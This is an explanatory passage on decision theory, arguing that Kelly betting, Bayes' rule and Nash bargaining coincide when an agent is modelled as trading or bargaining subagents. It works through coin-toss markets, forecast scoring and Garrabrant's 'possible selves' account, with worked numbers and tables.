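# Kelly Betting, Bayesian Updating and Nash Bargaining Among Subagents

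## The three rules and the subagents who follow them

Kelly betting, from the theory of gambling and investment, sets how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, sets how far evidence should shift one's confidence between competing hypotheses. The Nash bargaining solution, from game theory, picks one agreement out of all those that two or more parties could reach. Economists and computer scientists have found links between some of these rules, and since about 2018 writers on internet forums about rationality have gone further and claimed that all three are fundamentally the same. Their argument depends on treating a single agent as made up of many smaller parts, called subagents, that each have beliefs, preferences, or both.

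### Why split one agent into many

Decision theory usually models an agent as having one set of probabilities and one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the higher number. John Wentworth's forum post *Why Subagents?* starts with a person who will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings produces this behaviour, but nobody can exploit it, because the person never pays for a series of swaps that ends with the original pizza. Two subagents can produce it if one wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap.

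Wentworth's larger example is a financial market. Few things are harder to exploit than a market, yet markets don't in general have a utility function, because their trades depend on which traders hold the money, and that depends on history. Human choices also depend on history, so Wentworth suggests that people act somewhat like a committee in constant negotiation. A later forum post, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, connects the idea to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind* and to Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a collection of parts.

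Wentworth's result covers only preferences between outcomes that are certain, and he left the version with probabilities as an open problem. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he later wrote with David Lorell, qualifies even the simpler result, because subagents who can make binding deals would bargain away their vetoes. So nobody has shown that a mind must be made of subagents. The picture is still useful because a forecaster torn between two theories of a coin behaves a good deal like two forecasters, each sure of one theory, who bet from a shared bankroll.

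There are two main accounts of how subagents decide what the agent they form will do. One is an internal market. Each subagent owns part of the collective's money, or of some token that works like money, and trades on its own beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to outcomes. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti interpreted such degrees of belief through betting, a history that *KellyBench* (2026), a paper on betting as a test of AI systems, traces up to Kelly. The subagents trade claims, such as a ticket that pays one dollar if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. A claim's market price is the price at which purchases and sales balance. It lies between zero and one dollar, so one can read it as the collective's probability that the claim will pay. A subagent's wealth share is the fraction of the collective's money that it holds. When the claims pay out, wealth shares move towards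 the subagents who bet well, so the collective may act differently next time even if no subagent has changed its beliefs.

The other account is an internal bargain, in which the subagents consider the options open to the whole agent and agree on one. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of forum posts, relies heavily on such bargains. Garrabrant's example is an agent with one part that wants to play a video game and another that wants to save the world. These two parts may agree on every fact but want different things.

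A sensible agreement between the subagents is at least Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option would make one of them better off, by its own estimate, without making another worse off. Usually many options are Pareto optimal. A common way to choose among them is to multiply each subagent's expected utility by a weight and take the option with the largest total. A weight resembles a wealth share, since both measure influence, but nothing assumed so far makes them equal. For example, a collective could fix the weights permanently at one half each while its members' wealth changes.

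### Two subagents and a coin

Suppose an agent has 200 dollars and two subagents, A and B, who hold 100 dollars each. Somebody is about to toss a coin that is probably unfair. A gives heads a probability of 60 percent and B gives it 10 percent, and neither changes its estimate however the tosses land.

A bookmaker now offers even money on either side, so a winning one-dollar bet earns one dollar in profit. A expects to profit from a bet on heads. How much should A stake?

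Kelly betting means staking so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that pays b dollars of profit per dollar staked, on an event with probability p, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write the Kelly stake as a fraction f of wealth:

f = (bp − (1 − p)) / b

At even money, b is 1 and the formula simplifies to 2p − 1. For A this is 0.2, so A stakes 20 dollars on heads. For claims, the rule is f = (p − m) / (1 − m), where m is the price of a claim. Even money means a price of 50 cents. B thinks tails is 90 percent likely, so it buys claims on tails and stakes (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 of its wealth, or 80 dollars.

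The logarithm makes A far more cautious than a bettor who cares only about expected wealth:

| A's stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Expected wealth | Long-run growth per toss, if A is right about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | +2.0% |
| $50 | $150 | $50 | $110 | −3.3% |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | ruin at the first tails |

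Expected wealth rises with the stake, all the way up to 100 dollars. But a bettor who stakes half their wealth on every toss loses money over time, even with the odds in their favour. The growth figures apply when A stakes a fixed fraction of current wealth on every toss and heads comes up 60 percent of the time.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule by considering a gambler whose private wire gives him the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is noisy, each report is only probably right. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of his money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction. He also described an equivalent bet for when the bookmaker takes no cut, in which the gambler bets all his money on every toss and divides it in proportion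 to the probabilities, ignoring the posted odds. A would put 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel, leaving the same net bet of 20 dollars on heads.

Kelly's rule of maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth applies only when the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, with no reinvestment, who should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. He also conceded that if the game stops after some number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke.

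A and B have now staked 20 dollars on heads and 80 on tails, and the bookmaker has to cover the difference. If they could trade only with each other, the price of a claim on heads would have to fall below 50 cents, because at 50 cents B would want to sell far more claims than A would want to buy.

### Evidence about who is right

Suppose a third person thinks A's theory and B's theory are equally likely, then sees the coin land heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. For A's theory the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and for B's it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total is 0.35, so A's theory now has probability 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 percent, and B's has about 14 percent.

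Working in odds is often quicker. One heads moves the odds from 1:1 to 6:1 in favour of A. If the next toss is tails, to which A gave 0.4 and B gave 0.9, the odds become 2.4 to 0.9, or 8:3, and A's theory falls back to about 73 percent. The order of the tosses makes no difference. Money and preferences don't matter either, because nobody in this calculation stakes anything or chooses between options. That makes Bayes' rule look unlike the other two rules.

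### The largest product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a chance to cooperate, if they bargain equally well and know each other's tastes. He gave each of them a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, but doesn't fix the zero or the size of the unit. Nash set the zero at what each person gets if they fail to cooperate, now called the disagreement point, and left the size of the unit arbitrary.

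He then set conditions for a fair bargain. The two must not settle on an option if another would suit both of them better. Removing options they would have passed over must not change their choice. If the situation is the same for both, they must gain equally. Nash proved that, when the parties may also agree on a lottery between options, the only solution that meets these conditions is the option with the largest product of the two gains.

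In his own example, Bill and Jack barter. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product of 56, so the ball goes to Jack. Doubling every number in Bill's column would double every product and leave the bargain unchanged, whereas a rule that added up the gains would start to favour Bill. The product rule therefore doesn't require comparing a unit of Bill's satisfaction with a unit of Jack's.

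Nash assumed equal skill. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dropped that assumption in 1972, as Anbarci and Sun recount, and Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, took the unequal case further. Each gain now carries an exponent, the party's bargaining power, and the powers sum to one. For two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂, disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂, and powers α and 1 − α, the solution maximises

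(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains the exponents as votes. If one party has three of the four votes, its gain appears three times in the product and the other party's gain appears once. Taking the fourth root of the product gives exponents of 3/4 and 1/4 without changing which option ranks highest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Garrabrant's divided agent has ten free hours. One part values each hour of play at 1, and the other values each hour of work at 1. If they cannot agree, the agent plays for two hours and wastes the rest, so the disagreement point is 2 for the player and 0 for the worker. With x hours of play and equal bargaining powers, the product of their gains is (x − 2)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 6. Each part then gains four hours over the disagreement point. If the player instead has a power of 3/4, it gets three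 quarters of the eight hours at stake, so x = 8.

### One rule or three

The original papers give little sign that the three rules are related. Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, after his death. Nash built on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Six years later, Kelly cited their book to explain why he didn't use the theory. He thought a cost function that could describe any human endeavour was too general to illuminate communication. Maximising expected log wealth was a much older idea, which the tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* credits to Bernoulli. But Kelly insisted that his reason for using the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used it because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

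Later work linked the three rules. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that in a market of Kelly bettors, money moves between bettors exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses. Blog and forum posts spread this result to a wider audience, and *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses it to grade forecasting models by having them bet against one another and comparing their bankrolls. In 2022 Garrabrant connected Kelly betting to Nash bargaining, arguing that a Kelly bettor acts as if its possible future selves, one for each outcome, had struck a Nash bargain over its money. He groups such methods under the name "geometric rationality" because they tend to maximise a geometric expectation, which is the product of values each raised to the power of its probability. He lists Bayesian updating as "arguably" another such method.

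Written out, the resemblance is striking. Taking the logarithm of the Nash product does not change which option comes out on top, and it turns the product into a sum:

Kelly: maximise p × log(wealth if heads) + (1 − p) × log(wealth if tails)

Nash: maximise α × log(first party's gain) + (1 − α) × log(second party's gain)

The two lines are the same if probabilities replace bargaining powers and wealth replaces gains. This substitution needs a defence, because Kelly's two terms describe one bettor's money in two outcomes, only one of which will happen, while Nash's describe two parties who both exist and are both bound by the result. Abram Demski's post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* represents the deflationary view, and its title contradicts Kelly's own explanation for the logarithm.

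So the three rules may be one rule under three names, or they may be separate rules that agree in a special case. The difference affects how A and B make decisions together. Suppose the coin lands heads and A wins money from B. If there is one rule, A also gets more say in how the two spend the evening, and the internal market and the internal bargain are two descriptions of a single process. If there are three, A has earned money and perhaps some trust about coins, but how much say it should have over the evening is still an open question.

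## Wealth as belief in a market of Kelly bettors

If there is no bookmaker, A and B, with 100 dollars each, can trade with each other. A still gives heads a 60 percent chance and B gives it 10 percent. An auctioneer, who takes no cut, sets the price at which A wants to buy exactly as many claims on heads as B wants to sell. After the coin lands, A's and B's shares of the total wealth match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives their two theories, although neither of them used the rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

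### From stakes to Bayes' rule

Write m for the price of a claim on heads, w for a bettor's wealth and p for the probability it gives to heads. If p is above m, the Kelly stake is a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of the bettor's wealth. Each dollar buys 1/m claims, so if the coin lands heads it earns a profit of (1 − m) / m dollars. The profit on the whole stake is

w × (p − m) / (1 − m) × (1 − m) / m = w × (p − m) / m

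Adding the bettor's original wealth w gives w × p / m. If the coin lands tails, the bettor loses the stake and keeps w × (1 − p) / (1 − m). A bettor whose p is below m buys claims on tails at a price of 1 − m, and the same algebra leads to the same two results. So for every Kelly bettor in the market:

Wealth after heads = w × p / m

Wealth after tails = w × (1 − p) / (1 − m)

Kelly's equivalent bet, in which the gambler spreads all his money over the outcomes in proportion to his probabilities, leads to the same result in fewer steps. He spends pw dollars on heads, which buys pw/m claims. Each claim pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, so he then has pw/m dollars. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives this version for a horse race with any number of horses. Each race multiplies the gambler's wealth by the fraction he bet on the winner divided by the fraction implied by the odds,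 and these factors multiply together over many races.

The price follows from the fact that the auctioneer neither adds money nor takes any out. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the bettors' wealth shares, which add up to one. After heads, their new shares must also add up to one:

w₁p₁ / m + w₂p₂ / m + … = 1

Multiplying both sides by m gives m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, so the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth shares. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this pricing theorem by balancing the money at risk against the money paid out, and they credit Mark Rubinstein with a more complicated derivation in the 1970s.

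Now substitute the price into the formula for wealth after heads. Bettor 1's new share is

w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of probabilities:

| In the market | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Bettor's wealth share before the toss | Prior probability of a hypothesis |
| Bettor's probability for what happened | Probability the hypothesis gave to what happened |
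| Price of the claim that paid out | Total probability of what happened |
| Bettor's wealth share after the toss | Posterior probability of the hypothesis |

The model assumes that bettors take the price as given and infer nothing from it about what others know. This is a strong assumption for human traders. If B sees somebody eagerly buying claims on heads, B might suspect that the buyer knows something about the coin, and in economic theory fully rational traders who reason this way end up not trading at all. The assumption is easier to accept for subagents that each stand for a fixed hypothesis, because a hypothesis about a coin includes no beliefs about other traders.

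### Two tosses with A and B

A and B each hold half the money, so the price is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. At 35 cents, A stakes 38.46 dollars on heads and B stakes 71.43 dollars on tails. Each gets 109.89 claims. One claim on heads and one on tails together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so the auctioneer breaks even.

The coin lands heads. A now has 100 × 0.6 / 0.35 = 171.43 dollars and B has 28.57, or 6/7 and 1/7 of the total. These shares match the 86 and 14 percent that the third person in the coin example got from Bayes' rule.

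For the next toss the price is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 53 cents. A stakes only 26 dollars of its 171 because the price is now close to its estimate. The table shows the possible results of the second toss.

| Tosses so far | A's money | B's money | A's share | Price of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 | 1/2 | 0.350 |
| Heads | $171.43 | $28.57 | 6/7 | 0.529 |
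| Heads, heads | $194.59 | $5.41 | 36/37 | 0.586 |
| Heads, tails | $145.45 | $54.55 | 8/11 | 0.464 |

The shares come out the same even if A and B bet with the bookmaker. At his even odds, their stakes leave A with 120 dollars and B with 20 after heads, which is again a ratio of six to one. The bookmaker's price affects their total money but cancels out of the ratio between them.

Someone who saw only A and B's combined bets couldn't tell there were two bettors. A's 20 dollars on heads and B's 80 on tails make a net bet of 60 dollars on tails. A single Kelly bettor with 200 dollars who gives heads a 35 percent chance would also stake 60 dollars on tails. After heads, both the pair and the single bettor have 140 dollars. If the single bettor now updates by Bayes' rule to 37/70, it stakes 8 dollars on heads next. The pair makes the same net bet, since A stakes 24 dollars on heads and B stakes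 16 on tails. For bets on the coin, then, an internal market and a single Bayesian mind are interchangeable descriptions of the agent.

### Learning without a change of mind

The price moves from 35 cents to 53 after one heads, although neither A nor B revises its estimate. The price is the average of their estimates weighted by money, and A now has more money.

Like the bettors' beliefs, the hypotheses in an ordinary Bayesian reasoner stay fixed. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time gives the same forecast after a hundred tosses as before the first. Evidence changes only how much weight the reasoner gives each hypothesis, and in the market the wealth shares serve as these weights.

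Someone has to choose how much money each bettor starts with, and that choice works as the prior. If A had started with 20 dollars and B with 180, the first price would have been 15 cents, and after heads A would have held 40 percent of the money. A person who was 10 percent confident in A's theory would also be 40 percent confident after seeing heads. A poor starting distribution therefore distorts the price. If A is rich for reasons unrelated to coins, such as an inheritance, the price will reflect that until enough tosses have outweighed it.

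Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore claim that, if the truth was drawn from the starting distribution of wealth, Kelly bettors summarise all past evidence in the best possible way. They call this assumption often too strong, and they offer a guarantee that doesn't need it.

### The cost of not knowing whom to trust

The guarantee concerns log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. The penalty is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is large when a confident forecast turns out wrong. Penalties add up over rounds.

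Over any series of tosses, a trader's share is multiplied each time by its probability for the result over the market's. Its final share is therefore its starting share times the probability it gave to the whole series, divided by the probability the market gave to the whole series. No trader can hold more than all the money, so this number is at most one. It follows that

market's probability for the series ≥ starting share × trader's probability for the series

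and, taking logarithms,

market's log loss ≤ trader's log loss + ln(1 / starting share)

For example, A gave heads followed by tails a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, B gave it 0.09, and the market gave it 0.35 × 33/70 = 0.165. The market's probability is lower than A's but well above the guaranteed minimum of half of A's, which is 0.12.

The inequality holds for every trader, including whichever one turns out to be best. If two traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 2, or 0.69. The limit is 4.6 for a hundred such traders and 13.8 for a million. These limits apply to the whole series, however long, so over a thousand tosses a market of a hundred traders has an average loss per toss less than 0.005 above its best trader's. The proof makes no assumption about where the results come from, so the bound holds even if someone chooses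 each one to make the market's loss as large as possible. It also holds if the traders revise their beliefs between rounds.

A market that matches its best trader can still be inaccurate if all its traders are wrong. Suppose the coin lands heads 35 percent of the time. The opening price of A and B's market was exactly right, but the price will not stay there. Each heads multiplies the odds in A's favour by 6, and each tails multiplies them by 4/9. After a typical hundred tosses, with 35 heads, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for A, and the price is close to 60 cents. B loses because giving heads only 10 percent produces more log loss than A's overestimate does.

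A market in which no money changed hands would have done better here, because the price would have stayed at 35 cents. But this doesn't count against the equivalence, because a Bayesian who considered only these two theories would make the same mistake. Bayes' rule moves confidence towards whichever hypothesis predicts best on its own, even when an equal mixture of the two would predict better than either.

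### A hundred traders

A market with more traders is more likely to include one whose belief is close to the truth. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, each starting with an equal share of the money and a fixed belief drawn at random between zero and one. The true probability of the event was 0.5, and the market ran for 150 rounds. The price stayed extremely close to the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had occurred.

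They also looked at who held the money after 15 rounds, when the event had happened 10 times. The formula for wealth gives a trader with belief p a factor of p for each success and 1 − p for each failure, so its wealth should be proportional to p¹⁰ × (1 − p)⁵. A Bayesian who started with every value of p equally likely would hold a Beta distribution of the same shape after those 15 rounds. The simulated wealth matched this shape almost perfectly, with a peak near two thirds. By the formula, a trader at that peak should have had about 3.4 percent of the money, compared with about 1.5 percent for a trader whose belief was 50 percent and less than 0.2 percent for one whose belief was 90 percent.

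In a workshop version of the paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues show a different run with 3 successes in 15, and the wealth fits the corresponding Beta distribution just as well.

The trader who put the probability at 50 percent was right, but after 15 rounds it held less than half as much wealth as each of the traders near two thirds, who had been lucky. A Bayesian who saw 10 successes in 15 would have favoured the wrong values of p to exactly the same extent. The simulation checks the algebra and shows how quickly a hundred traders with fixed beliefs can collectively come to resemble one observer who updates on evidence. It can't show that real traders behave this way, since its bettors follow the Kelly rule by construction.

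Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that when only some traders are Kelly bettors, money still moves among those traders according to Bayes' rule. This follows from the ratio argument, because the price cancels no matter who set it. But the price is no longer a simple wealth-weighted average of beliefs, and it depends on the other traders' attitudes to risk.

### Forecasts that change before the event

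So far, every bet has paid out before the next one begins, but many forecasts change repeatedly before the event they predict. An election model, for example, might publish a new probability every day for months. Beuoy uses Kelly bets to compare models of this kind, which requires working out what happens when traders who already hold claims want to trade again.

His example is a basketball game. Over the four quarters, Bob puts the home team's chance of winning at 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent, while Alice puts it at 50, 50, 80 and 80. They have the same average log loss, because they made the same four forecasts in a different order. But Alice seems to be a quarter ahead of Bob.

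Each starts with 50 dollars. The opening price is 65 cents, and Bob buys 32.97 claims on the home team from Alice for 21.43 dollars. A quarter later, Bob has lowered his estimate to 50 percent and the price has fallen to 50 cents, so his cash and claims are worth 45.05 dollars. Beuoy interprets this as the probability that Bob has the right model falling from 50 to 45 percent while the game is still going on. By the last quarter both estimate 80 percent, so they close out all their bets, and Bob has about 41 dollars no matter who wins.

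Existing positions alter the price at which the market clears. With cash and claims both expressed as fractions of the total money, and a seller's claims counted as negative, the formula is

price = (sum of belief × cash) / (1 − sum of belief × claims held)

If nobody holds any claims, the denominator is one and the price is the wealth-weighted average again.

Suppose A and B have traded at 35 cents, and before the toss B examines the coin and raises its estimate of heads from 10 to 50 percent. A's estimate stays at 60 percent. In Beuoy's bookkeeping, A has 61.54 dollars in cash and 109.89 claims on heads, while B has 138.46 dollars in cash and owes a dollar on each of those claims if the coin lands heads. Averaging their beliefs weighted by cash would put the price at 53 cents, but the formula gives 56 because it also counts the claims, which are worth more now that B has raised its estimate.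 Valued at 56 cents each, they bring A's wealth to 123.26 dollars and reduce B's to 76.74, and the average of 60 and 50 percent with those weights is 56 percent. The pricing theorem therefore still holds, but price and wealth now depend on each other, so one has to solve for both together.

In this example A's share has risen from 50 to 62 percent without a toss. Beuoy shows that the formula for the bettors' holdings matches Bayes' theorem if the prior is the current market value of a bettor's portfolio. This connection is looser than in the coin market. To treat B's revision as evidence under Bayes' rule, we would need to know how likely A and B each thought such a revision was, and neither bet on that.

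Beuoy tested whether the method works as a scoring system on an invented sport in which a team wins by reaching 100 points with a lead of at least two. In each test, a correct model and a flawed one forecast 10,000 simulated games. The table shows how often each method gave the correct model the better score. The Brier score is a penalty based on squared error.

| Flaw in the wrong model | Kelly bankroll | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
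|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a team 53% per point, truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Gives a team 50% per point, truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Follows a meaningless random variable | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The betting contest is best at detecting models that change their forecasts for no good reason, because such models buy high and sell low. It does worse than simple averages in one of the four cases. Its advantage grows when each model carries its bankroll over between games, as a posterior becomes the next prior. Beuoy ran 110 pairings of models with different point probabilities. After one game, the betting method was the most accurate in 50 pairings and the averages in 46. After five games, the betting method was the most accurate in 98 and the averages in 11. Beuoy was testing his own method, in a sport simple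 enough for one model to be exactly right.

He also ran it on the 2023 NBA playoffs, where his own model lost to one from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which finished with 63.8 percent of the money. Much of that came from one play. With a second left in a playoff game, FiveThirtyEight gave the Celtics a 19 percent chance of winning and Beuoy's model gave them 5 percent. The Celtics then scored, and FiveThirtyEight's share rose from 47 to 69 percent.

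### Which predictors get rich

It is tempting to conclude that money in such a market flows to the better predictors, but this depends on what "better" means. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
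| Forecaster | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The forecaster is closer to the truth than the price by squared error, but a forecaster who bets by the Kelly rule can expect to get back only 72 cents of each dollar. The price does better on log loss, with an expected penalty of 2.09 against the forecaster's 2.73, mostly because the forecaster gave only 4 percent to the most likely outcome.

The logarithm of p/m, the bettor's probability divided by the market price, is the price's log loss minus the bettor's. A Kelly bettor's wealth therefore grows in the long run exactly when the bettor's average log loss is lower than the price's. *KellyBench* gives the rule of thumb that wealth grows when the bettor's model is closer to the truth than the market is, which holds if closeness is measured by log loss. Other traders can rank higher under other measures of accuracy.

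Log loss is a severe standard for real forecasters. Gu and colleagues simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by AI models about events on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. They found Kelly betting highly unstable and attributed this to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. With one model's forecasts, Kelly's return was 139 percentage points below that of a staking rule derived from squared error. With another model's forecasts, it was 1,220 points above, but the confidence interval was more than 200 million points wide. Forecasts that are good on average can still include a few disastrous ones, and a Kelly bettor bears the full losses from those.

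A bettor who assigns zero probability to something that then happens loses all its money and can never win any back, because it has nothing left to stake. Bayes' rule likewise gives a refuted hypothesis a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If every bettor had ruled out what happened, the price of the winning claim would have been zero, nobody would have held one, and updating either wealth or beliefs would have required dividing by zero.

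## Kelly betting as a Nash bargain among possible selves

The model stipulates that the bettors in that market follow the Kelly rule. Kelly's own reason for the rule, that it makes money grow fastest over a long run of reinvested bets, doesn't apply to someone who will bet only once. Garrabrant's justification, a bargain among possible future selves, applies even to a single bet.

### Two selves and one wallet

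Garrabrant imagines himself in A's position. He has 100 dollars, and his eyes are closed in front of a coin that he thinks has a 60 percent chance of showing heads. He can bet on either side at even odds. When he opens his eyes, he will be either a heads-self, who sees heads, or a tails-self, who sees tails. Only one of them will ever exist, but the bet affects both, so Garrabrant counts both as stakeholders. The heads-self has a 60 percent stake in the decision and the tails-self has 40 percent, because those are their chances of existing.

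If each self bets its own share of the 100 dollars on its own world, 60 dollars go on heads and 40 on tails. This is equivalent to the Kelly bet, a net stake of 20 dollars on heads. One could instead count a dollar in the heads-self's hands as worth 1.5 times as much as a dollar in the tails-self's hands and stake all 100 on heads, which maximises expected wealth. Garrabrant objects that 40 of those dollars belong to the tails-self, and that staking them on heads takes them from their owner.

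Garrabrant adds a claim about ownership to Kelly's arithmetic, and this claim can change how much a gambler should stake. Kelly thought the gambler with an allowance of a dollar a week should stake all of it. In Garrabrant's account, if that dollar were everything the gambler owned and the coin were A's, his two possible selves would divide it 60 to 40, and he would stake the difference, 20 cents. Garrabrant's argument doesn't depend on repeated bets, so it doesn't matter that the gambler can't reinvest his winnings.

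Garrabrant compares possible selves to members of a society to argue that a self that may never exist should still own something. Somebody who stakes everything on A's coin ten times in a row has a 0.6 percent chance of ending with 102,400 dollars and otherwise has nothing. The expected amount is 619 dollars, but all of it sits with one very unlikely self. He thinks this would be fine if the lucky self could send money to the others, but it can't. He sees the same fault in a society that maximises total utility and so gives everything to whichever member gets the most satisfaction out of each dollar. A reader who cares only about expected money can reply that nobody is left poor in a world that never happens. There is little to say against this beyond the intuition that the tails-self has a claim.

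### Marge

The single Kelly bettor who bets the same as A and B combined is a character Garrabrant calls Marge. She knows nothing about coins but thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. Garrabrant calls the match between her bet and theirs compositionality. Any group of Kelly bettors who face the same odds will, combined, bet like one Kelly bettor who has all their money and the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

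The property disappears if everybody stakes everything on the side they think likelier:

| | A | B | A and B combined | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly bets | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Everything on the likelier side | $100 on heads | $100 on tails | no net bet | $200 on tails |

At even money, a Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief p stakes w × (2p − 1) on heads, with a negative stake meaning a bet on tails. This equals 2wp − w, and both terms add when bettors pool their money. An all-in bettor uses p only to choose a side, so the stakes being added don't show how far each bettor's p is from one half.

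Garrabrant compares betting everything on the favourite to bloc voting, in which each bloc votes as its majority wishes, so the result depends on who is in which bloc. He compares Kelly betting to proportional representation, in which the boundaries between blocs make no difference. He suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw these boundaries. He also explains half-Kelly betting, the cautious practice of staking half the Kelly amount, as a Kelly bettor sharing a wallet equally with somebody who never bets.

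### Odds that are not even

So far the selves have not had to bargain, because each could bet its own money alone. Suppose a claim on heads costs 40 cents, so a winning dollar earns a profit of $1.50 on heads and 67 cents on tails. Separate bets still work. The heads-self's $60 becomes $150 if heads comes up, and the tails-self's $40 becomes $66.67 if tails does. But the person is still betting against himself, and it is no longer obvious how much of each bet to cancel.

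*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* solves this with a side payment. The self with the weaker case agrees not to bet, and the other self pays it what its bet would have won. Here the heads-self pays the tails-self 26.67 of its 60 dollars. The tails-self then holds 66.67 dollars in cash, and the heads-self stakes its remaining 33.33 on heads. This matches the Kelly stake of (1.5 × 0.6 − 0.4) / 1.5, or one third of the bankroll. Neither self gains or loses by the arrangement, since the stake grows to 83.33 dollars after heads and the total is still 150.

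This works because the bookmaker's odds on the two sides are consistent, so backing both sides loses nothing. Real bookmakers take a cut. Garrabrant supposes that a winning dollar earns only 95 cents on either side. If the two selves bet separately, the person has 60 × 1.95 = 117 dollars after heads and 40 × 1.95 = 78 after tails. If he instead withdrew 40 dollars from each side and left 20 on heads, he would have 119 after heads and 80 after tails, so both selves would be two dollars better off.

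Both selves would also do at least as well with any other stake on heads between 17.89 and 22 dollars. Raising the stake within this range helps the heads-self and hurts the tails-self. Every stake in the range is Pareto optimal, so avoiding waste doesn't settle the choice. The selves need a way to share what they save, and Garrabrant has them strike a Nash bargain.

Each self's utility is the money it will have, the disagreement point is no money, and each self's bargaining power is its probability. The bargain therefore maximises

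(money after heads)^0.6 × (money after tails)^0.4

This is the geometric expectation of wealth, so the bargain has to give the Kelly bet. The arithmetic is easiest if all the money is measured in dollars after heads. Each dollar staked on heads means one dollar less after tails and 95 cents more after heads. If the person staked everything on heads, he would have 195 dollars after heads, so that is the total to divide. As with the ten free hours, each party takes a share equal to its bargaining power. The heads-self takes 60 percent, or 117 dollars. The tails-self takes the other 78, which converts to 82.11 dollars after tails at 95 cents each. The person therefore stakes 17.89 dollars.

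| Bet | After heads | After tails | Expected wealth | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| $60 on heads and $40 on tails | $117.00 | $78.00 | $101.40 | $99.48 |
| $20 on heads | $119.00 | $80.00 | $103.40 | $101.52 |
| $17.89 on heads | $117.00 | $82.11 | $103.04 | $101.55 |
| $100 on heads | $195.00 | $0.00 | $117.00 | $0.00 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues' formula for the Kelly stake also gives 17.89 percent when b = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The geometric expectations of the last two sensible bets are within three cents of each other, so a bettor who got the bargain slightly wrong would lose very little.

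The heads-self ends up with exactly what it would have had from betting alone, and the tails-self gets the whole saving of 4.11 dollars. This is an odd way to share the gains from an agreement. It happens because the disagreement point leaves both selves with no money, so they bargain over everything the person has rather than over the saving.

Garrabrant gives another reason to call the result fair. Suppose we measure each self's money in units of what it gets from the bargain, so that 117 dollars after heads and 82.11 dollars after tails both count as 1. Then no bet gives a probability-weighted average above 1, and no bet leaves the worse-off self with more than 1. Anyone who wants either the best average or the best outcome for the worse-off self can therefore accept the result. Garrabrant proves that such units exist for any Nash bargain, although somebody who started with different units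 might reject the result by either standard.

### What the bargain assumes

The derivation assumes that each self's utility is linear in money, that the selves get nothing if they fail to agree, and that uncertainty about the coin counts as uncertainty about who one is. Changing any of these assumptions changes the bet.

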